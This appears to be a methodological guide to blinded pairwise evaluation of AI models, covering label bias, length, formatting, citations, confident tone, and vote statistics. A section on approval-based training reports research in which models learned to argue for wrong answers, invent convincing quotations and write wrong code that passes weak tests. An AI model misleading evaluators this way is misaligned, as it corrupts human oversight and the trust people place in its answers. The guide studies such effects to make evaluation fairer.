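Part of the shift may come from Queneau's fame, since the label on his passages gave his name as well as calling them human-written. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only with language models as the evaluators. Using language models as evaluators doesn't avoid label bias, since the labels shifted their judgments by 34.3 points in the main experiment. These labels also distinguished human from AI writing. Labels that distinguish two AI brands, such as Claude and GPT, may have a smaller effect, or a larger one among people who feel strongly about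 the brands.

### Experiments in which labels did little

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and had them click on targets in three rounds. In one round they told the students that AI was predicting their movements, and in another that AI was adjusting the mouse to signals from their bodies. Neither was true. The students' expectations of their own performance rose from 3.6 on a 7-point scale for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for both AI versions. But their ratings of workload and usability afterwards did not differ reliably between rounds, and neither did their speed or accuracy.

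In interviews, however, most of the students said they had noticed the AI's help, some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster", and none suspected a trick. An informal judgement is much more like these interviews than a standard usability questionnaire, so the study is less reassuring than its main result suggests.

It also doesn't conflict as much as it seems to with the finding that a "new" mouse led to fewer misses. The students' error rate was 9.0% with the plain mouse and 8.2% with the supposedly predictive one. That is about 9% fewer errors, nearly the same improvement as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but with 28 people the difference could easily be chance. The supposed body-sensing mouse showed no such improvement. Von Felten and colleagues also didn't have people vote on which mouse they preferred, and preference is where the "new" label had its largest effect.

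There are contrary results for text too. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a breakup. Humans wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Some participants were told that humans wrote everything, some that AI did, and the rest nothing about authorship. Among the 641 people in the first experiment, GPT-4's advice was rated higher under either label. It scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality with the AI label, while human advice scored 3.64 with the human label. The label itself had no statistically significant effect.

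However, the analysis excluded 288 of the 931 people who started that experiment because they could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about authorship. In the second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time the label had a clear effect, with advice averaging 3.91 when labeled as human and 3.60 when labeled as AI. The real author made a larger difference, and GPT-4 still came out ahead, with its advice averaging 4.05 against 3.46 for advice written by people.

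People may often overlook labels. In a German experiment, labeling a short text about nutrition as AI-generated barely changed its ratings (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Only about 42% of the people shown the label reported that the text had mentioned a source.

So a label seems to matter when people notice it and the real difference is small. In the second advice experiment, the real difference was 0.59 points and the label's effect was 0.31, too small to change the winner. In the literary experiment, GPT-4's lead was slim, and correct labels eliminated it. Comparisons between leading models tend to resemble the literary experiment, since their real differences are often only a few points. People are also likely to notice the name of a model they have just picked from a menu.

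### What to hide, and from whom

Medicine has used blinding for much longer, and some trials have had two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, one knowing which treatment each patient received and the other not. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), a meta-analysis of such within-trial comparisons, concludes with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably overstate the benefit of a treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes that require judgement, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) puts the exaggeration at a ratio of 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a drug multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51. When the same review pooled studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, blinding the assessors made no difference (a ratio of 1.01).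 *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) cites an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations in patients' own reports when they know their treatment, and adds that no statistical technique can reliably correct such a bias afterwards. That is a reason to hide the models' names rather than measure each user's expectations and adjust for them, which Morabito and colleagues also allow.

Evaluators should not see a model's name, developer, version number or release date, or the logo and colours of a familiar app, because all of these create expectations. If evaluators have to chat with the models, both should appear in the same plain window, labelled A and B. Nobody should mention that one of them is new, or which one their company already pays for.

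Whoever writes the prompts should finish them before seeing any answers, and both models should receive them unchanged. Follow-up questions are harder to control because they depend on the first answer, but hiding the models' names at least keeps the evaluator from being more patient with a favourite.

Whoever sets up the test will know which model is which, and can give it away by a remark or by seeming keener on one of the answers. Clinical trials face the same problem with unblinded staff, whose attitudes towards patients can affect the results. The organiser should therefore stay out of the judging and keep the list of which model wrote each answer hidden until all the verdicts are in. Someone working alone can have a short script collect the answers, shuffle them and save the list in a separate file.

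Hiding the models' names also hides price, speed and a company's record on privacy, which are good reasons to choose one product over another. A buyer can weigh these separately after judging quality, so they don't inadvertently raise the quality score.

### What hidden names leave in place

In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, people with a more positive attitude to AI gave the advice higher ratings, whoever had written it. Hiding the models' names does not remove this difference between evaluators, so if one person gives model A a 4 and another gives model B a 3, that is weak evidence that A is better. A fair comparison needs the same people to judge both models.

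A blind test can still favour one model because of the prompter's habits. Someone who has used a model for a year has probably learned to phrase requests in a way that suits it, and will phrase the test prompts the same way. In the experiment with GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, rewording the problems was enough to change the winner. Collecting prompts from several people with different habits reduces the problem.

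Hiding the models' names also does not help an evaluator who cannot tell whether an answer is right, or one who is comparing two products with different harnesses. Evaluators can still see the length and formatting of the answers, and either can determine which answer they prefer.

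## Control how the answers look

Even when the models' names are hidden, people treat an answer's length, layout, citations and confident tone as clues to its quality. This is reasonable because good answers often have these features. But a model can also add them to a poor answer, and anyone who writes a prompt can ask for them.

### Length

A long answer may include more relevant points, exceptions and reasons for its conclusion, or it may be mostly padding. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. This difference can't show whether voters liked the length itself or the extra content.

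Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, went further and reversed which answer was longer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 tasks of the kind large American law firms do, such as revising an indemnification clause, at three levels of quality. Only the system prompt changed between levels. It told the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions for each task and level so that one unusually good draft could not decide the result.

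The levels were close in quality. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a check, picked the excellent version over the good one 69 times in 100, and the good one over the intermediate one 67 times. Other methods, such as using models of different sizes, separated the levels more clearly, but the researchers wanted a test hard enough that judges could fail it.

Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the three versions, alternating between two methods from one task to the next. They either compared the versions in pairs or scored each one with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The version meant to be better won 66.9% of the pairwise comparisons, but with rubric scores it came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Pairwise comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric.

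Pairwise comparison therefore looks both better and cheaper, but length could explain much of the lawyers' success with it. The version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and a typical excellent version was twice as long as the intermediate one. A judge who knew no law could have scored 99.3% by always choosing the longer document, though the lawyers clearly weren't doing that.

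In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent version from each pair and regenerated the intermediate one to reverse the length gap. If the excellent version had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 800, the new intermediate version would have about 2,200. The prompt still asked for the lower quality, with an added instruction about length. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the new pairs, giving 300 judgements to compare with their earlier ones.

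| Pair | Judgements | Excellent version won, original lengths | Excellent version won, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original lead came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

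50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and the paper's confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues caution that this does not isolate a bias towards length. A longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, so the regenerated versions may have deserved some of their extra wins. Rewriting a document to hit a word count may also change its quality in other ways. If the rewriting mostly added padding, the lawyers were rewarding length even more than the estimate suggests.

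The lawyers seem to have responded more to which version was longer than to how much longer it was. In the original pairs, the better version won 64.0% of the time when the length gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over about 960. So cutting a gap from 1,000 words to 300 may not reduce the influence of length much.

Not everyone prefers longer answers. In the study of citations described below, researchers who compared answers to scientific questions showed no clear preference about length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that paid online raters liked longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

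### Layout

Headings and lists help readers find what they need. A model that understands a problem can often divide it into sensible parts, but a model can put words in bold without understanding the problem.

Readers tend to choose answers with more formatting. In the Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of preferred answers used bold, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones, and 38.8% of preferred answers used lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 blind votes from compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena. Of the formatting features it measured, bold was the most strongly associated with winning. An answer that used one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%.

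That figure adjusts for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, but not for length, and longer answers have more text to put in bold. Isolating the effect of formatting requires pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built 200 such pairs for each feature by removing it from answers that had it, but they showed the pairs only to model judges, most of which strongly preferred the bold version. Before the real comparison, a team could show its own evaluators a few dozen pairs like these to find out how much bold or lists affect their votes.

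*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports distinct differences in how often models use bold, headings, numbered lists and bullet points. A reader's taste for headings will therefore consistently favour the same model instead of cancelling out across answers. These differences can also reveal which model wrote an answer, despite the blinding.

### Citations

A citation lets the reader check a claim, and citing sources at least requires a model to connect its answer to something. But a citation can be irrelevant or invented, and the reader has to open the source to find out.

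*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how citations relate to people's choices between answers to scientific questions. Most of the data comes from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted on answers from 23 models. The analysis covers 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had at least one citation and one answer clearly won.

People preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer of them. The measure of variety is the Shannon index,

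−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites a single paper four times scores 0. Citing each of the four papers twice also scores 2, but uses eight citations instead of four. Other things equal, readers would tend to prefer the answer with four citations to either of the others.

Both effects are small. An answer with one standard deviation more variety than the other had a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and an answer with one standard deviation more citations had a 3.5-point lower chance. Having more content that the other answer lacked was associated with a 4.2-point higher chance, while the effects of length and of the citations' age were too small to distinguish from random variation. A smaller dataset of 169 comparisons between two models showed effects in the same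 direction, and readers in it also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

So using many references may not impress specialists, and may even put them off. But these findings are correlations, and every answer already had some citations, so Hou and colleagues can't say whether adding citations to an answer with none would help it. They also didn't measure whether the cited papers support the claims, though that support is the main reason to want citations.

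### Confident tone

Confidence is a useful clue in people who know their limits, because they hedge when they are unsure, but models do this only a little. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. A hedge is therefore worth noticing, but its absence is not very reassuring, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A reader who saw one right answer and one wrong one, and always picked the more confident one, would be correct about 56% of the time, if they guessed when both sounded equally sure.

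Some of the questions left out information the model needed. Only 27 of the 471 attempts to answer them stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and the rest read as though the question had been complete.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a prompt could change how many errors people notice. Five models, all long outdated, summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Some were told to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it well. Paid online raters, who could not see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer and were allowed to look up facts. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

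| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the answer styles by number of errors in the opposite order to the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They also rated assertive answers slightly higher for overall quality and cautious ones lowest.

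The experiment has some weaknesses. The prompts changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and a quarter of them were refusals, which the table leaves out. The researchers were also not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The sample was small, and the study also tested simple and complex language. If the sample was split evenly, each instruction had about 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. It is fairly clear that the raters missed most of the errors, and missed more when the tone was assertive, but it is doubtful that the assertive prompt also caused more errors.

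The figures still give a rough idea of how much a prompt can hide errors. Raters reported errors at about 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive answers and 21% for answers with no instruction. If the same ratios held for two other models, a weaker model with errors in 20% of its answers, prompted to be assertive, would appear to have errors in 1.8% of them. A stronger model with errors in 10% of its answers and no special prompt would appear to have them in 2.1%, so the weaker model would look slightly more accurate.

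A newer experiment changed the tone of explanations without changing their content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. They had planted a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the explanations. They also varied the tone, which was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "clear"). People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

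These averages must include some explanations without a planted flaw, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones overall. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confidence might make readers less willing to object to anything, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either way, a confident model would receive fewer complaints than a cautious one with the same faults.

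Tone did not reliably affect whether people agreed with the judgement or said they would trust the system. When people compare models, a confident tone may therefore distort their answers to "which of these contains a mistake?" more than their answers to "which do you prefer?"

Park and colleagues also found that missing steps are hard to notice. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with something left out. Readers may use length as a clue partly because they can't easily tell whether a short answer is concise or incomplete.

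### Staged prompts

A prompt can also make a model show more of its analysis. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared the output of a single prompt with that of a prompt scaffold, which leads a model through four operations as it analyses a collection of documents: identify hidden assumptions, look for what is missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions. The test used 758 documents about machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

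Model judges preferred the staged version. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured it by margins of 15.6% to 32.0%, and two judges from other companies also favoured it, by somewhat smaller margins. When asked which output was better, with no criteria, models chose the staged one 96.2% of the time.

Four human experts compared the outputs without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the staged version for the depth of its inferences, and the fourth saw no real difference.

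The paper's explanation is that specialists already know much of what their documents leave unsaid. The staged version did best with the model judges at bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought the staged one stated the obvious. The explanation is plausible, but four experts across three fields are too few to establish it. The staged version could still be better for a newcomer to hand surgery, who might be glad to have the obvious stated.

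Prompts can therefore make a model look better than it is, at least to some judges. In *JudgmentBench*, too, an instruction to write more raised the win rate of the deliberately weaker versions from about 30% to 56%. But none of these experiments gave only the weaker of two models a prompt that improved how its answers looked, as someone trying to sell that model would. The clearest case of a weaker model overtaking a stronger one is still the experiment with GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, which reworded the user's requests to both models.

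### Training that rewards approval

A model may also have learned to be convincing before anyone writes a prompt. Companies commonly train models on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing them.

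*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF, without telling evaluators which version they were seeing. In one task, 35 people read a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, and its argument for that choice. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

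Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with training based on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with training based on task-specific feedback. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

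The evaluators spent slightly more time checking the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed those tests. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. After reading made-up quotations full of figures, one evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

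These results may not apply directly to current models, because both models were small and are now old. Three minutes is also very little time for a long passage. For programming, the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, as a stand-in for how the students checked code, and used no human ratings. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often.

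If two companies trained their models differently, a blinded evaluator may still accept more wrong answers from one model than from the other. Removing bold text and matching answer lengths won't fix this, because the arguments in those answers are misleading.

### Ways to make answers look alike, and what they cost

The simplest way to control length is to ask both models for the same number of words. Models often miss the target, so Yang and colleagues used a script that adjusted the requested number and tried again until the result was within 5% of the length they wanted. A limit can remove useful content from one answer and force padding into the other. It may also disadvantage a model that writes well at its usual length. It can lower quality in less obvious ways too, as the limit in Claude Code seems to have done. A limit that the real reader would set anyway, such as one page for a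 memo, does the least harm because keeping to it is part of the task.

An evaluator can also measure the effect of length instead of removing it, by having people judge each pair twice, once with the lengths reversed. If the assumption behind the *JudgmentBench* estimate holds, averaging the two win rates cancels the effect of length, just as averaging over swapped labels cancels the effect of a name. For the lawyers, the average of 70.3% and 43.7% is 57.0%, so the excellent version would still win, but by much less than in the original result. This takes twice as many judgements, and the regenerated answers may differ in more than length.

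Plain rendering means showing both answers in the same font, without bold, headings or list markers. This removes formatting that can sway votes and makes the models harder to recognise. But formatting also helps readers, especially in step-by-step instructions, tables and code. The loss is greater for a model that organises its answers with headings than for one that writes in paragraphs. A milder version hides only the look of the app and keeps each model's formatting, which suits an evaluator who counts good layout as part of a good answer.

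A more thorough method is to have a third model rewrite both answers in one format. This can even out length, layout and tone, but the rewriting model may change what the answers claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible cause of an X-ray finding, and the rewritten sentence gave it as the cause.

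Even when the models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed how certain it sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to decrease it. Instructing them to preserve the certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. These rates are approximate because they come from a model judge, and even people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain.

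Rewriting is therefore particularly unfair to a model that hedges in the right places. If model A writes that a drug may cause a side effect and model B writes that it does, the rewritten versions could be identical, and A would get no credit for its caution. Repeated rewriting can make this worse. When one Claude model paraphrased the medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The rewriting model might also correct an error in one answer or add one to the other. Someone should compare at least a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals to check for lost hedges and changed facts.

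The last remedy is to leave the answers unchanged and ask raters separately which is more accurate and which is better written, instead of asking only which is better. Some evidence suggests that this directs attention to accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' data, factual errors had little effect on a single overall score, but people who had first looked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. The drawback is that the list of questions influences the verdict, and a quality nobody thought to ask about may count for less.

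Asking separate questions also doesn't guarantee separate judgements. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also found more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression apparently affected their other ratings. Using different raters for each question, as the researchers did for quality, errors and tone, keeps a person's rating of style from affecting their rating of accuracy. But style can still affect accuracy ratings directly. The raters who missed errors in assertive answers had been asked specifically about errors.

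Breaking quality into many small questions can also hide real differences. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench* did little better than chance at identifying the better version, and the two versions got the same score on about three quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria. Different rubrics might have done better. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it's unclear whether length affects rubric scores less than it affects pairwise choices.

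A team with thousands of votes can also use *style control*, a statistical adjustment that estimates model strength with length and formatting held equal. A small team can instead run the comparison twice, once with the original answers and once after equalising whatever differs most in their presentation. If the same model wins both times, presentation probably did not decide the result. If the winner changes, the team needs to check whether equalising removed something that may be a good reason to choose a model, such as clear headings, or something that is not, such as an unjustified tone of certainty.

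## Run and count a blinded pairwise comparison

Even with hidden names and matched layouts, an organiser can bias a comparison by choosing requests that suit one model, regenerating its weak answers, or stopping the vote while it is ahead. Agreeing on the rules in advance removes most of these opportunities. A few colleagues can use the procedure below to compare two models with a spreadsheet.

### The procedure, in order

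1. Agree on the question, the verdict rule and the treatment of ties. "Which answer would you rather send to a client?" is easier to judge than "Which is better?" The verdict rule should state how many votes to collect and how large a lead counts as a win. A tie can count as half a win for each side, drop out, or go in a separate column. This choice alone can move the win rate by tens of points.

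2. Draw the requests from real use. Taking every twentieth message from last month's log is safer than writing or hand-picking requests. If two people or companies disagree about which model is better, each should supply half of the requests, and the organiser should report the two halves separately as well as together.

3. Generate the answers under frozen settings and keep the first one each model gives. Suppose a model gives a good answer 60% of the time. Someone who generates three and keeps the best will have a good one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If a request fails for a technical reason, such as a dropped connection, the same rerun rule should apply to both models.

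4. Render the answers alike, as far as the team has decided to. The organiser should also delete any words in which a model names itself or its maker.

5. Randomise which answer goes on which side, since some judges favour a position. In a small test, each model should be on the left in exactly half of the pairs. Model judges can have this bias badly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, left OpenAI's models out of their panel of judges partly for this reason, and showed every pair to the remaining judges in both orders.

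6. Have someone who isn't judging hold the key, meaning the list of which model wrote which answer. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a clinical trial, a single employee kept the key until the final analysis was complete, so nobody could choose exclusions to suit a favoured result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement. Each participant put 62 questions to ten models and later rated the 620 answers with the names removed, but may have remembered some of them.

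7. Collect the votes. Judges should vote alone, after a few practice pairs that don't count. The participants in that study practised on five questions with example ratings, then spent about 60 hours each on the real ones. A randomised order spread their fatigue evenly across the models, but most colleagues would prefer a shorter test.

8. Once all the votes are in, ask the judges which model they think wrote each answer, and why. They should have the option of saying "don't know". Asking earlier would make them think about brands while they are still judging.

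9. Open the key and apply the verdict rule. Keeping the requests, answers and votes allows anyone who doubts the result to recount it.

### How to read the judges' guesses

Most clinical trials never measure whether their blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Researchers also have no established way to ask about blinding or analyse the answers, according to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*. One common measure is Bang's blinding index, the share of answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. If judges guess right for 55 pairs out of 100, guess wrong for 25 and say "don't know" for 20, the index is 0.30.

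An index of 1 means every guess was right, and random guessing gives 0 on average. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, treats blinding as generally successful up to an index of 0.30, though that limit is only a convention.

The index can be high even if judges didn't recognise a model's style. In clinical trials, patients sometimes assume they got the real treatment whether they did or not, so the index approaches 1 in the treated group and −1 in the other. Judges who admire model A may similarly assume that A wrote the better answer in each pair. If A wins 70% of the votes and every judge guesses this way, 70% of the guesses will be right and the index will be 0.40.

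To detect this, the organiser can calculate the index separately for the votes that A won and the votes that A lost. In the example, it would be 1 for the wins and −1 for the losses. If judges really recognise A's style, the index should be above zero in both groups. Judges' reasons also help, since a reason like "it always ends with a question" is evidence of recognition, unlike "it was the better answer".

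If some judges recognise the models, their votes may still be fair. The organiser can show everyone a few extra pairs, ask them to guess which model wrote each answer, and then compare the votes of the good guessers with those of the poor ones. If both groups prefer A by a similar margin, recognition probably didn't decide the result. If only the good guessers prefer A, its reputation may be responsible, but they may also be more experienced users who notice more. Repeating the vote with the answers displayed more plainly, or with judges who have used neither model, could help show which explanation is right.

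Nobody can completely hide a model's identity from someone determined to find it. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a scorer correctly identified ten models, hidden behind random code names, from one-word answers to more than 90 questions. The scorer recorded the guesses before reading the key. The best twenty questions were enough to identify eight of the ten. In another test, models with a system prompt were still identifiable 91% to 94% of the time from a list of 94. A one-word answer has no headings and almost no tone, so plain rendering can't remove all the clues. Longer texts also have clues in their vocabulary. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, shuffling the words barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

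These methods compare many answers with stored profiles or train software on a large sample. A colleague reading one pair at a time has much less evidence. But someone with a stake in the result could probably work out which model is which if they could send the anonymous models their own questions. Collecting all the requests before the vote prevents that.

### How many votes it takes

Suppose model A wins eight votes out of ten. If the judges had no preference and every vote were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be

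2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 0.11

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get eight, nine and ten wins. So if two models were equally good, about one test in nine would give a result at least this lopsided. Researchers usually want this probability, the two-sided *p*-value, below 0.05. Nine wins out of ten would give 0.02.

The number of votes needed depends on how strong the preference really is. If *w* is A's true win rate, the test will detect the preference 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power) when the number of votes is about

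*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*w*(1 − *w*))) / (*w* − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

A team that can collect only 50 votes will therefore detect large preferences but miss most small ones. A 27 to 23 split wouldn't show that the models are equally good. Excluding ties further increases the number of comparisons needed. If judges call 40% of pairs a tie, getting 783 decided votes takes about 1,305 comparisons.

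The table also assumes that the votes are independent, but ten people who vote on the same pair are all reacting to the same two answers. If one model happened to misread that request, most of them will vote against it. The usual correction is

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *N* is the total number of votes, *m* is the number of judges per request, and *r* is the correlation between two votes on the same request. With ten judges on each of 20 requests and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 votes are worth 200 / 2.8, or about 71 independent ones. That is enough to detect a true win rate of 70% but far too few for 60%.

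A team should usually add more requests rather than more judges. With 20 requests and this correlation, the votes of even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 100 independent votes. Two judges on each of 117 requests would cast 234 votes, worth 195 independent ones.

Votes from the same judge are also correlated. Someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the terser model, so 20 votes from one person provide less information than 20 votes from 20 people. An analyst can account for either kind of correlation by resampling votes in groups, by request or by judge, when calculating the margin of error.

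The number of votes should also stay fixed once voting begins. In a hundred-vote test, an organiser who checks the result after every ten votes and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 can more than double the 5% risk of declaring a winner between equal models.

### Votes or separate scores

Judges can also score each answer on its own instead of choosing between two. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features influence scores or pairwise choices more. Their judges were four open Llama and Qwen models, all now outdated. For each pair of answers from MT-Bench, an older set of test conversations, they recorded which answer the judge preferred. They then instructed another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing any facts or correcting any errors.

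The rewriting flipped about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores from 1 to 7. All three styles had almost the same effect.

In a further test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the models that had written the MT-Bench answers, then made only the answers from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. With models as judges, these three rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and moved less when the ranking came from scores. A company might do something similar to sell a weaker model.

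The scores may be stable partly because they are coarse. When two answers had followed all their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of the pairwise comparisons. A tie was the correct result here, but a judge who gives most answers the same score could also miss small but real differences, much as the lawyers did when scoring with rubrics in *JudgmentBench*. The judges still scored an answer that followed the instructions above an assertive one that broke them, but a broken formatting rule is easier to notice than a slightly weaker legal argument.

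Pairwise votes can also be inconsistent when a test includes three or more models. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in about 8% to 11% of the cases they checked.

When comparing two models, judges can vote for the better answer in each pair, then mark whether each answer is good enough to use. The vote can pick up small differences, and the marks show whether the winning model's answers are good enough to use. A model could win 70% of the votes even if nobody would send its answers to a client.

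### A full example with doctors as judges

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The comparison used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A Claude model first reworded the questions slightly to protect privacy.

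149 practising American doctors made 1,156 comparisons on questions from their own specialties. For each question, the software picked two of the four systems at random and showed their answers in the same format, on randomly assigned sides. The doctors compared the answers on five dimensions, using a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They took a median of about two minutes. A hundred saw only the text, and the other 49 also saw the citations. The researchers planned the statistics in advance and analysed the votes without knowing which system was which.

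The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results from the doctors who saw only text:

| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
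| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence ranked first on every dimension and GPT-5.5 ranked last. How large the lead looks depends on how ties are counted. On accuracy, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, lost in 14.7%, and tied in 40.3%. Its win rate is 45% if ties stay in the total but don't count as wins, 65% if each tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are excluded.

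Length mattered for all four systems. The win differences for accuracy were:

| | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 |

OpenEvidence was ahead even when its answer was shorter, so length can't explain its lead. But length may largely explain why GPT-5.5 came last. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, while the other three systems' answers were about equally long. Averaging the two columns roughly estimates the scores if every system wrote the longer answer half of the time. OpenEvidence would get 26.6, Claude −6.9, Gemini −9.7 and GPT-5.5 −10.6, so the three general models would be almost level. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is shaky because it rarely wrote the longer answer. Its short answers may also have left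 out things that doctors needed.

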